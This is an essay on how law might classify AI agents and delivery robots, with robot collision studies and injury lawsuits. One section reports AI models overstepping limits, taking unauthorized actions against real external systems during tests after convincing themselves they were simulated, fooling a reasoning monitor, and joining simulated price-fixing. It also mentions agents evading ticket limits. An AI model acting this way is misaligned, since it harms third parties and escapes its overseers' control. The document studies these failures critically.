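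The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by potential harm. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) object that this approach overlooks the relationships people form with machines. They would classify a system by how deeply it is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and independent thinking. A regulator would score its involvement in each area as minimal, moderate or deep, and use the pattern of scores to assign the system to a tier.

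Their lowest tier, "Confined Actors", includes factory robot arms and recommendation algorithms, which would mainly face stricter product liability and safety rules. The middle tier, "Socially-Aware Interactors", includes companion robots and AI tutors, whose makers and deployers would owe duties of care to the people who rely on them. The machines would also receive some legal protection, for instance against arbitrary deactivation, to protect people attached to them from harm. The top tier is for future systems deeply involved in all four areas, which would have a limited form of legal personhood.

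These tiers don't reflect how much a system can affect. A trading program that could lose a pension fund's savings has almost no social involvement, so on a plain reading it belongs in the lowest tier, one below an AI tutor. Ning and Ding acknowledge that systems that don't deal with people, such as trading programs, may need different definitions.

The boundaries between the tiers are also unclear. A delivery robot processes camera images, finds its way along the street and plans a route, so it would probably score at least moderately on computing, the physical world and thinking, but minimally on social life. It therefore wouldn't fit the lowest tier, which is for systems with substantial scores in only one or two areas, or the middle tier, which requires at least a moderate social score.

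A system can also change tiers even if the machine itself doesn't change. In one of Ning and Ding's examples, a cleaning robot becomes an elderly person's main companion. Ning and Ding would reassess systems periodically, such as after a major update or a year of use. That makes sense for the elderly person, since losing the robot could now hurt her. But the manufacturer would take on new duties because a customer had become attached to its product, and it might not know about the attachment until someone asked her.

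Companies would also have an incentive to design products that stay just below a threshold. Ning and Ding call this "tier gaming" and want independent auditors to check for it. A simple rule about payments would be easier to police than a score for social involvement, although a company could still evade it by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

Any set of tiers also needs a definition of what it covers. Raji and Bashir found only one government framework dedicated to agentic AI, Singapore's, and they report that it states there is no consensus on what defines an agent. A statute would have to specify, for example, whether a program that pays invoices on a fixed schedule is an AI agent or ordinary software. The payment rule would not need this distinction if it applied to any automated payment above a certain amount.

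### Malicious bots and authorized AI agents

Pattison and colleagues use a simpler division, between malicious bots and AI agents that act with a user's authority. They argue that older bots mostly did things no human user could do, such as harvesting data in bulk, and often served an unscrupulous company. An AI agent can do such things too, but its developer can restrict it to what its user is able and entitled to do.

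Under one proposal, a person allowed to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated AI agent. In return, the agent should identify itself and show that a user has authorized it. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat AI agents, and could restrict them only in response to a concrete risk. Each restriction would have to serve its stated purpose, be the mildest measure that works, and do more good than harm.

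Under this test, the theatre could limit an AI agent to one request a second to protect its booking system. It probably couldn't justify banning AI agents entirely on those grounds, since the limit would be enough. A ban meant only to push customers toward the theatre's own app would also fail. A support group for bereaved parents could exclude AI agents, because Pattison and colleagues accept that some online spaces should be for people.

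A platform might reply that it can already stop customers from lending their logins to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise pay for, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. This answer is convincing for an AI agent that only plays a film or fetches a page for its user, but less so if the developer also benefits, for example by copying what the AI agent reads to train its next model.

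Pattison and colleagues would treat such copying as a breach of the user's authority, but the website receives the same requests whether or not the developer keeps a copy, so its operator can't always tell whether an AI agent is staying within that authority. They cite Cloudflare figures showing that, at the peak in 2025, programs collecting training data generated as much as 32 times the traffic of AI agents acting for users. If even a small share of those programs passed as authorized AI agents, they could outnumber the real ones. Signed requests would help the operator block a developer only after catching it.

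This proposal would need new legislation in the United States, where businesses generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept this and suggest that Congress or the states begin with rules on disclosure. They also think the FTC could already act against a platform that sells a subscription while secretly blocking its customers' AI agents, because the customers might have spent their money elsewhere if they had known.

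### Legal duties without rights

IDs and tiers mostly leave legal duties with people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some duties to the software. It focuses on AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and could therefore break the law just as competently.

If a user asks for twenty concert tickets when the limit is four per customer, an AI agent designed only to fulfil requests might open five accounts under invented names, although a 2016 US law prohibits getting around the technical controls that enforce such limits. A law-following AI agent would refuse, even if nobody was likely to notice the violation. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical analysis of the proposal, explains that O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that put the user's request above the law "AI henchmen", and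 that customers may well prefer them.

Current law imposes duties only on persons, which poses a difficulty for the proposal. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe admits that asking an AI system to obey the law currently makes little more sense than asking a cow to, because no law applies to either.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by asking whether the same conduct would be illegal if a human did it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that new AI safety laws in California and New York describe some dangers this way, as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose legal duties on AI agents without granting them rights. Texas already does something similar with delivery robots, which must follow pedestrian rules but don't have pedestrians' rights.

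Kolt gives an example of why real duties could matter. The founder of a startup tells three AI agents to research the market, design a product and prepare a pitch for investors, and then doesn't supervise them. The third produces glowing forecasts that may amount to fraud. The founder didn't write or read them, so it may be hard to show that any human committed a wrong. If the AI agent itself had a duty not to deceive investors, its breach could be the wrong that vicarious liability requires.

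Nobody can jail a program or fine one that owns nothing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* describes how O'Keefe and colleagues combine approval of a system's design before use with sanctions afterwards. Approval could work even if punishment doesn't deter the software, since a regulator could test whether it refuses illegal requests and keep it off the market if it doesn't. Any later financial sanction would have to fall on a person or company.

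Warner's draft, for example, places several duties on the custodial user agent itself, including a duty to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and a ban on benefiting itself at the user's expense. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the software complies, and the FTC can hold the provider responsible for a pattern of violations. One unauthorized purchase might not count as a pattern, but under another clause the FTC must set up procedures for deregistering a provider whose software has violated a duty.

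Prosecutors and regulators also have reason to pursue companies. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents and models, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, a claim that does not require an AI agent to have duties of its own.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* raises the more technical objection that developers can't simply write the law into a modern AI system as a list of rules, because its behaviour comes from training and is not fully predictable. A regulator can therefore test whether a system usually refuses illegal requests, but can't guarantee that it always will.

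A system might also obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. If each customer may buy only four tickets, it might buy four for the user and four more in the name of her mother, who has no interest in the concert. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests designing AI systems to adopt what Hart called the "internal point of view", which means accepting the law as a standard for their conduct instead of just trying to avoid punishment. This would suit software, which doesn't fear punishment. But it would be hard to verify, because a system that accepts a rule could behave the same during tests as one that has only learned to comply while being tested.

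### Legal personhood and the laws against it

Full legal personhood would go further, because a legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI agent with this status could own money and therefore lose it. Chaffer and colleagues point out that maritime law has long allowed ships themselves to be held liable, because their owners might be unknown or far away. They see personhood for AI agents as a similarly practical device. People can support it without thinking that software has feelings or deserves respect.

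CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) presents the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and its founders would have to disclose who owns it. The post argues that AI agents need resources to do anything, above all computing power, and that a court can find and confiscate those resources if an A-corp holds them. A theatre whose website crashed under requests from an A-corp's AI agents could sue the A-corp without working out which agents had sent them.

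The theatre would recover its losses only if the A-corp had enough assets. An owner could put $500 into one and let it cause $50,000 of damage, much as people already use shell companies. Ning and Ding cite a warning from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that AI personhood could allow "responsibility laundering", in which humans use the machine to avoid responsibility. Compulsory insurance, which states already require for delivery robots, would reduce this risk but make A-corps more expensive to run.

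An AI agent that does ordinary shopping has little need for rights of its own. If the theatre takes the fan's money and sends no tickets, the fan can demand a refund herself. Rights would matter more for something like Kolt's startup if its AI agents signed contracts over many months with little human involvement. Even then, the founder could form an ordinary company to hold the contracts.

Idaho and Utah have rejected AI personhood in advance, through laws that Ning and Ding describe as explicit declarations that AI is not a legal person. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants and the weather, which suggests that its legislators were worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as well as software.

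These laws would probably not prevent a state from adopting law-following AI, because giving an AI a duty but no rights falls well short of making it a legal person, and a legislature can amend its own statute. They might not rule out A-corps either, because the legal person would be the company and the AI systems would only manage it. However, a judge in Utah could reasonably see that as a way around the ban.

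## Whether machines can carry out the duties of a human role

A legislature can give a machine a pedestrian's duties or refuse to treat it as a person, but neither decision changes what the machine can do. To yield to someone in a crosswalk, a robot has to detect the person and then stop or steer away in time. An AI agent has to keep to a $500 spending limit even when buying a $1,900 ticket would complete its task.

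Machines fail at such duties for different reasons. A robot may fail to detect the wheelchair or the sheet of glass in front of it. It may detect a problem but have no way to deal with it, as when its wheels are stuck. Some AI agents have continued a task even though they had good evidence that they should stop and were able to do so. A new legal category would help with some of these failures much more than with others.

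### Who moved aside on an Arizona campus

Starship began running 30 delivery robots at Northern Arizona University in 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed ten busy spots on campus over five days in autumn 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes and the breaks between classes, when robots and students were most likely to meet. The robots travelled at four miles per hour, a brisk walking pace.

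Collisions are too rare to study in a week, so the researchers measured near misses. They timed the gap between one party leaving the place where the two paths crossed and the other arriving there. A gap of 1.5 seconds or less counted as a dangerous conflict, and a gap of up to three seconds as a moderate one. They excluded gaps of more than five seconds and encounters that people had started on purpose.

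That left 201 encounters, 169 of them with pedestrians and 23 with cyclists. More than half of these 192 were moderate or dangerous conflicts, and 40 were dangerous. In 12 cases the gap was zero, meaning that the robot and the person collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot, as when somebody steps over it.

Pedestrians swerved in 105 of their 169 encounters with the robots, or 62 percent, and came to a complete stop in only three. The study's totals imply that the robots stopped completely in about a third of all encounters and seldom swerved. Stopping is a good way to yield if the robot is still off to one side. If it stops in somebody's path, it avoids hitting them, but they still have to walk around it. The robot reached the crossing point first in 57 percent of encounters, and those encounters tended to be more severe.

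A duty to yield to pedestrians is supposed to let them keep walking, and on this campus most of them changed course. The figures don't show that robots broke a yielding rule 105 times, though, because people also swerve around each other and the study has no comparison with students meeting students. Some pedestrians probably stepped aside early because it was easy.

In the 28 dangerous conflicts where the robot arrived first, half the pedestrians took no evasive action. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that they may not have seen the robot, or may have expected it to get out of the way. They point out that a machine less than two feet tall is easy to miss.

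### Broken pavement and the walk button

University paths are usually wide and in good repair. In 2021 Pittsburgh tried robots on ordinary city sidewalks in a six-month pilot with a start-up called Kiwibot. The robots weighed 34 pounds and had a top speed of about four miles per hour. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), a Carnegie Mellon University study, is based on 16 observations of the robots, totaling 25 hours, and eight short interviews with passers-by.

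The robots already had trouble while they were mapping the area. Much of the Garfield neighbourhood was too difficult for them because its sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. Even on the better streets, robots got stuck on cracks and in a grate. One turned back at a vacuum hose lying across the sidewalk and tried again several times. Eventually a construction worker lifted the hose to let a robot pass underneath.

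Passers-by freed several robots, and some people seemed to enjoy helping. Late in the pilot, a stuck robot would sound a siren and display "HELP ME" on its screen. The company therefore relied partly on the unpaid work of strangers to meet its duty to keep the sidewalk clear. Other people took photographs and walked on. A wheelchair user might be unable to lift a robot that was blocking the way.

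The researchers saw no collisions or near collisions. They credit this to quiet routes and to software that stopped the robot whenever somebody came close. A woman in a wheelchair who met a robot in a crosswalk gave it five out of five for safety because it waited until she had moved. So at low speed and in light foot traffic, a robot can carry out its most important duty, which is to avoid hitting people.

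But the pilot took place in easy conditions. The company never ran more than three robots at once and kept them out of heavy rain and snow, and the team rarely saw disabled people encounter them. About 1,400 of the deliveries were simulated, and nine were real orders. The pilot's records list 17 incidents, including one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer, though most involved people kicking, tipping over or vandalizing the robots.

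Stopping also caused trouble. When a mother and four children gathered around a robot on the sidewalk, it stopped, and they stood around it for more than a minute. The software did what a yielding rule would require, but anyone behind them would have had to go around. A person in the robot's position would have said "excuse me" or stepped around the family.

*Sharing Spaces with Robots*, from the federally supported Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, notes that robots that take on pedestrians' responsibilities do not necessarily have their "cognitive and physical skills". One of its examples is pressing the walk button at a crosswalk. Where the walk signal comes on only after somebody presses the button, a robot without an arm must wait for a person to do it, take another route, or cross without the signal. In Florida, then, the robot may not have priority over turning cars until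 a stranger presses the button.

A city could fix that cheaply by making the walk signal automatic. Narrow or damaged pavement is more expensive to fix. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center notes that small-wheeled robots may have to occupy the only passable strip of a broken sidewalk, and that a wheelchair user needs a corridor at least 36 inches wide. On a five-foot sidewalk, a robot of the maximum width Pennsylvania allows, 32 inches, leaves only 28 inches, so it could keep to one side as instructed and still block a wheelchair user.

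Robots also break down in places where a person would walk away. In January 2026, a Coco Robotics robot stalled on railroad tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes before a train destroyed it, according to AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics*. Nobody was reported hurt. The company blamed a "rare hardware failure". A nearby worker might have moved the robot off the tracks, which better sensors would not have done.

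### A mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept moving into his path. His video shows it swerving in front of him then braking suddenly, so he ran into it. "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks," he said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). He said his scooter had been malfunctioning since. The video drew more than 26 million views, accusations that he had staged the collision, and some death threats.

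Serve said that the system "designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield right of way" had instead caused the robot to get in Chaney's way. The robot then detected a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, its fail-safe, as Chaney was accelerating to get around it. On Serve's account, the yielding software caused the obstruction, rather than a failure to detect him.

Two people who meet on a sidewalk often step the same way at first, then sort it out with a glance or a gesture. *Robots Among Us*, another observational study of delivery robots, points out that body language and eye contact are useless with a robot, which leaves people unsure where it will go next. The robot has to predict a person's route from their movement. A scooter accelerates and turns differently from somebody on foot, so a prediction that works for walkers may be wrong for its rider. Serve says it tests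 its robots around wheelchairs and other mobility devices, and after the collision it promised improvements. Chaney asked it to set up an accessibility council, which seems sensible because the people most likely to find such errors could advise the company before another occurs.

### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On March 22, 2026, a Serve delivery robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town. Two days later, a Coco delivery robot broke another shelter a few miles away. Nobody was hurt in either crash, and the city held the companies responsible for repair costs, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

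The crashes looked alike, but the companies gave different explanations. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the robot had three internal sensors so that one could catch what another missed, but that all three had failed at the same time. The robot's video showed that the glass was hard to see. If all three sensors struggle with clear glass, having three gives less protection than one might expect.

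Coco's Carl Hansen said his company's crash "was not a sensor malfunction". Dull light had made the glass difficult to detect, and a remote human operator who shared control of the robot had then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter, which broke the glass. Remote operators are supposed to make up for what the software can't do, but they rely on the robot's sensors and may miss the same things.

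Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than dirty glass, so a bus shelter that collects dirt and snow all winter may become harder to detect after a good rain. His laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound does not pass through glass as light does. Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. These fixes are reasonable for bus shelters but wouldn't necessarily help with a glass door left open across the sidewalk.

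Software shared across a fleet can also cause trouble even when no single robot has done much wrong. At the end of August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked another Chicago sidewalk. The company blamed a "deployment error" that made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A pedestrian's duties apply to each robot separately, so they don't limit how many robots a company may send down the same block.

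### What the companies count

After the bus shelter crash, Coco said that its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and had never before hit "a structure like this". That may well be true, but it covers only one kind of accident, not blocked ramps, people who trip or robots that stop in the road.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Government Technology reports that Coco and Serve told the city about "just a handful" of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. If a handful means five, that is about one every 6,000 miles. A residents' petition to pause the program had collected more than 350 incident reports by December 8 of that year, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Over the same distance, that would be about one every 85 miles.

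Neither figure is a good measure of the accident rate. Petitioners have a reason to report everything, several may describe the same event, and nobody has to prove what they saw, while companies have a reason to report only what the city requires. The two sides also seem to be counting different things. CBS News found that the most common theme in the residents' feedback was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, which operators may not count as a safety incident.

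Even injuries can be hard to classify. A Lincoln Park man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him.

Starship has far more experience than either company. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* gives the company's totals as more than 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings. Those totals would let readers calculate failure rates if Starship also gave a full count of collisions, obstructions and wrongly timed crossings. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* cites a 97 percent approval rate among students on American campuses, but students can like a robot even if it sometimes blocks ramps they don't use.

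The scale also makes rare errors matter. Starship's robots now cross roads more than 125,000 times a day, so a one-in-a-million mistake would happen about every eight days. In October 2026, one of the robots reportedly entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and passengers were reportedly injured, according to AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*. A small, slow robot can hurt people without touching them if a larger vehicle has to brake for it.

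Miles and crossings are also a weak measure of yielding, because a robot on an empty street has nobody to yield to. Encounters would be a better measure. The traffic counts in the Arizona study imply that about 3,000 robots passed the cameras, so roughly 1 pass in 15 led to an encounter close enough to record, and 1 in 75 led to a dangerous conflict. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted only the robots that crossed one edge of each site. Operators have cameras on every robot and could produce much better figures.

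### AI agents that kept going

An AI agent can usually read the rule it is supposed to follow, but it may still break it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' computer systems without permission.

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which each model had to obtain secret information from a target machine. Each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, so the people who set up the tests share the blame. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the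 evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The clearest case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the record and strengthened that evidence. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

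They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier steps of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model could recognize a real system, but that its work on the task had biased its judgment. This failure therefore differs in kind from a robot missing a pane of glass, and better information alone might not have prevented it.

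Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A third model stopped as soon as it realized that the systems were real, but this was partly luck, since it continued in most reruns.

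Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

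These tests don't measure how often a shopping agent ignores a price limit or a website's terms. The models were told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no aims beyond the assigned task. But in another of its examples, which is closer to commerce, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had previously described the practice as unethical.

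### Which failures a legal category can reduce

A new category helps most when a machine can't perform a duty, because the law can give the duty to somebody who can. Britain did this with the duty to make sure children wear seat belts in self-driving cars. For delivery robots, a statute could require the operator to send a person to a stuck machine within a set number of minutes. The length of that limit would matter. *Sharing the Sidewalk* reports that members of a Pittsburgh disability task force objected to a rule giving companies up to an hour to move an electric scooter that blocked the sidewalk, and the same objection would apply to a robot. Excusing the robot from the duty would solve the company's legal problem, but the robot would still block people's way.

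The law can do less about what a machine fails to detect. Changing a robot's legal status from "pedestrian" to "personal delivery device" will not help it detect glass. But a legislature can make the status depend on passing a test, much as Tennessee reportedly bars robots from crosswalks unless they can recognize signals and yield. A useful test would include clean glass, dull light and people using scooters and wheelchairs, and the state would have to repeat it after major software updates.

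Online, making the duty clear is often easier than improving the machine. For example, an order could include the user's spending limit. The Opus 4.7 result gives some reason to think this would help, since that model responded to signs that it lacked permission. But clear rules are not enough on their own, because some AI companies' bots have ignored robots.txt.

Legal categories have the least direct effect on an AI agent that understands its limits and carries on anyway. Treating it as an employee or a legal agent may decide who pays afterwards, which gives companies a reason to build it more carefully. Requiring approval before release would act earlier, but only helps if tests find the problem. Anthropic's own checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed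 the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

Controls that restrict what the software can do look more dependable. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. It also believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Similarly, a capped payment card would stop a shopping agent from buying the $1,900 ticket, however strong the case for buying it.

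## Who pays when the machine does harm

Spending caps and monitors can prevent some losses, but they don't help people whom machines have already hurt. In Texas, New Jersey and Arizona, people injured in collisions with delivery robots have sued or are preparing to. The robot's legal category is at most one piece of evidence in each case. The injured person also has to show that somebody was careless or that the robot was defective, and then collect from a defendant who can pay.

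### An Austin cyclist and the duty to yield

On September 10, 2024, a man riding an electric bicycle in Austin, Texas, collided with a robot crossing an intersection. The robot belonged to Avride, which makes delivery robots and self-driving cars. The man sued the company for up to $250,000 to cover medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025). US 105, a Texas radio station, reports that he amended his complaint to allege that the robot failed to yield and entered the intersection at an unsafe time. Avride denies the allegations and argues that his own negligence was a proximate cause of the collision, meaning a close enough cause to count in law. Both sides want a jury trial, but neither had filed any evidence at the start of October 2025.

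Texas law helps the cyclist because it requires delivery robots to yield to all other traffic. Avride's spokesperson Yulia Shveyko acknowledged this in a comment quoted by KFYO, saying the robots are "technically not pedestrians" and have to give way to bicycles, cars and people on foot. American courts often treat breaking a traffic rule as evidence of negligence, and some treat it as negligence in itself. The cyclist would still have to prove that the robot failed to yield and that this caused his injuries.

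If the same collision had happened in a Pennsylvania crosswalk, Avride might have been able to argue that the cyclist should have yielded, because cyclists on the road there generally have to yield to pedestrians, and the robot is legally a pedestrian. Away from a crosswalk, that status would matter less, since even human pedestrians usually have to yield to vehicles.

The yielding rule can also affect how a jury divides the blame. Texas law reduces an injured person's damages by his share of the fault, and he gets nothing if that share is more than half. If the jury put the cyclist's losses at $250,000 and found him 30 percent responsible, he would receive $175,000.

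Texas treats the company as the robot's operator only to judge compliance with traffic laws, and Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* contains the same limit. A court can use such a clause to decide that the company broke the yielding rule, but it must use ordinary civil law to decide whether the company owes the cyclist anything.

### A Jersey City cyclist with no robot statute to cite

Conor Shannon was cycling in Jersey City on October 22, 2025, when an Avride delivery robot entered the bike lane in front of him. The crash threw him over his handlebars and left him with a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*. A witness told News 12 New York that the robot had pulled into the street in his path. She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it continued its delivery.

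Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber, whose food delivery service uses Avride's robots. The lawyer had not filed the suit by mid-May 2026, and on July 17 *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described her as planning to sue. Avride declined to discuss the crash but said it programs its robots to follow traffic laws.

Pedestrian status seems to make no difference here. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking, writes that no uniform policies regulate delivery robots, and that it is unclear who is responsible when their safety systems fail. Without a special rule about yielding, Shannon would rely on ordinary negligence and argue that a careful company would not let its robot roll out in front of a bicycle. Calling the robot a pedestrian might even help him, because pedestrians must not step suddenly into the path of a vehicle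 that is too close to stop. Avride could reply that a cyclist owes pedestrians due care, but that argument would be weak if Shannon had no time to brake.

Uber has more money than most robot companies, which makes it an attractive defendant. But Shannon would probably have to show that Uber itself was careless, for example in sending out robots it knew were unsafe. His own dealings with Uber could also matter. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple injured in an Uber ride could not take the company to court because they had accepted terms requiring private arbitration. Michigan Public's *A court blocks a couple from suing Uber over a crash* (2024) reports that the couple said their daughter had agreed to the terms while ordering food. Uber would have a harder time using such terms against someone who was only cycling past.

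### A parking attendant in Arizona

On September 22, 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, waited for a Starship robot to pass, then walked behind it. It reversed into her and knocked her down. *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), a campus police report, records a four-inch cut on her arm and severe pain. In her lawsuit, she also claimed a spinal fracture. The robot then moved forward a few feet and reversed toward her again. A police analyst who watched the video wrote that it stopped before hitting her a second time, though some news accounts reported that it did hit her again. A Starship representative asked the police for her details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

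Her lawsuit, which became news in July 2026, alleges negligence and strict product liability (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Robot delivery gone wrong*, 2026). Starship blames her own negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party (Carey, *Can You Believe It?*, 2026). In a 2024 statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, the company described the contact as "at extremely low speed", which may be accurate, but even a slow robot can knock over a 73-year-old.

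The operating rules for Arizona's robots in Counsel Stack's *Operation requirements* (2026) list only duties, including a duty to yield to pedestrians, though news reports often describe the robots as having pedestrians' rights. Perez alleges that Starship broke this rule, which would support her negligence claim. Her product liability claim doesn't depend on the rule, because a robot that reverses into people without checking behind it would be dangerous whatever its legal status.

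Another Arizona rule may help Perez more. The company must have a human who can monitor or control the robot, and she is also suing the unnamed worker who had that job, alleging that the worker either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. If a jury finds the worker careless, Starship would normally be liable as the employer. If the software reversed the robot too quickly for anyone to react, she would have to prove a defect or show that the company itself was careless.

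### A $400,000 injury and $100,000 of insurance

Suppose a delivery robot hits a woman, causing $400,000 in medical costs, lost wages and pain. A jury finds the operator negligent and the woman blameless. The operator carries only the $100,000 of insurance that most robot statutes require.

If the operator is solvent, the insurer pays $100,000 and the operator pays the other $300,000. If the operator is bankrupt, she has to join its other creditors to claim that $300,000. If its debts, including hers, come to $2 million and it has $200,000 left to share equally, each creditor gets 10 cents on the dollar, so she receives $30,000. With the insurance, she has $130,000, less than a third of her loss. She would get even less if a bank had first claim on the company's assets.

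Calling the robot a pedestrian doesn't change any of these figures. If a separate company built the robot, she could sue that company, but she would have to prove a defect. She could also sue the company whose delivery app sent the robot. Under a definition like Missouri's, though, dispatching a robot does not by itself make that company an operator, so she would have to show that it was careless. If nobody was careless and the robot had no defect, even the insurer would owe her nothing.

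### A $50,000 loss caused by an AI agent

In another invented case, a concierge company offers its customers an AI agent built by a separate developer. A fan asks the agent for four seats at a small theatre, which sells its tickets through a ticketing website. The agent sends the website thousands of requests a second. The site crashes on the day the theatre's season goes on sale, and the theatre loses $50,000. The fan is the user, the concierge company is the deployer, and the ticketing website is the platform.

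The theatre's biggest difficulty may be that its loss was purely financial. The AI agent injured nobody and damaged none of the theatre's property. American courts often refuse compensation for such losses, whether the claim is for negligence or for a defective product. The website's owner might claim for interference with its servers, a kind of claim that the Ninth Circuit left open in Amazon's case against Perplexity, but the theatre doesn't own the servers.

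Even if a court gets past that obstacle, treating the requests as the fan's own act doesn't make her liable, because a reasonable person would not expect a request for four seats to crash a website. The theatre would do better to argue that the concierge company or the developer should have limited how many requests the software could send. It can argue this whatever role the law gives the AI agent.

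Treating the software as the fan's legal agent adds little, since the theatre is not trying to enforce a deal. If a legal agent isn't her employee, she would usually be liable for its carelessness only if she had authorized the conduct or been careless herself. Even if a court decided the concierge company was her legal agent, the company would still be responsible for its own negligence.

The employee comparison is more useful to the theatre because it identifies a business that could be liable. Under Diamantis's test of control and benefit, the concierge company looks like the employer, and the developer might count as one too if it kept enough control. The court would still have to find that the software's conduct was wrongful, but a person who deliberately sent a booking site thousands of requests a second would have little defence.

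A new category might make the responsible company easier to find, because an ID could link the requests to the fan's session and to the concierge company. But the company would have to pay for the software's mistake only if the statute also made it liable.

The ticketing website's position is much the same under all these approaches. The theatre could claim that the site broke their contract by failing to control its traffic, though the contract probably caps what the site owes. The other defendants could also blame the website. If a court put 60 percent of the fault on the concierge company, 30 percent on the developer and 10 percent on the website, their shares would be $30,000, $15,000 and $5,000. If the concierge company then went bankrupt, the theatre might lose that $30,000 or collect it from the other two, depending on how the state divides liability.

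### California bars one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed that October, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". It does so without defining what role the system has. The law covers systems that influence "physical or virtual environments", so it applies to delivery robots as well as AI agents online.

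The law is largely a precaution. No court had yet tested this defence, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the official analysis of the bill. Supporters did not want to wait for a ruling. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego complained that courts had taken 25 years to settle that Amazon's marketplace fell under the same product liability law as a corner store.

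In a hypothetical case from the analysis, a company sells navigation software for driverless cars without properly testing it around construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot escape liability by blaming the software's decision to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or testing was at fault.

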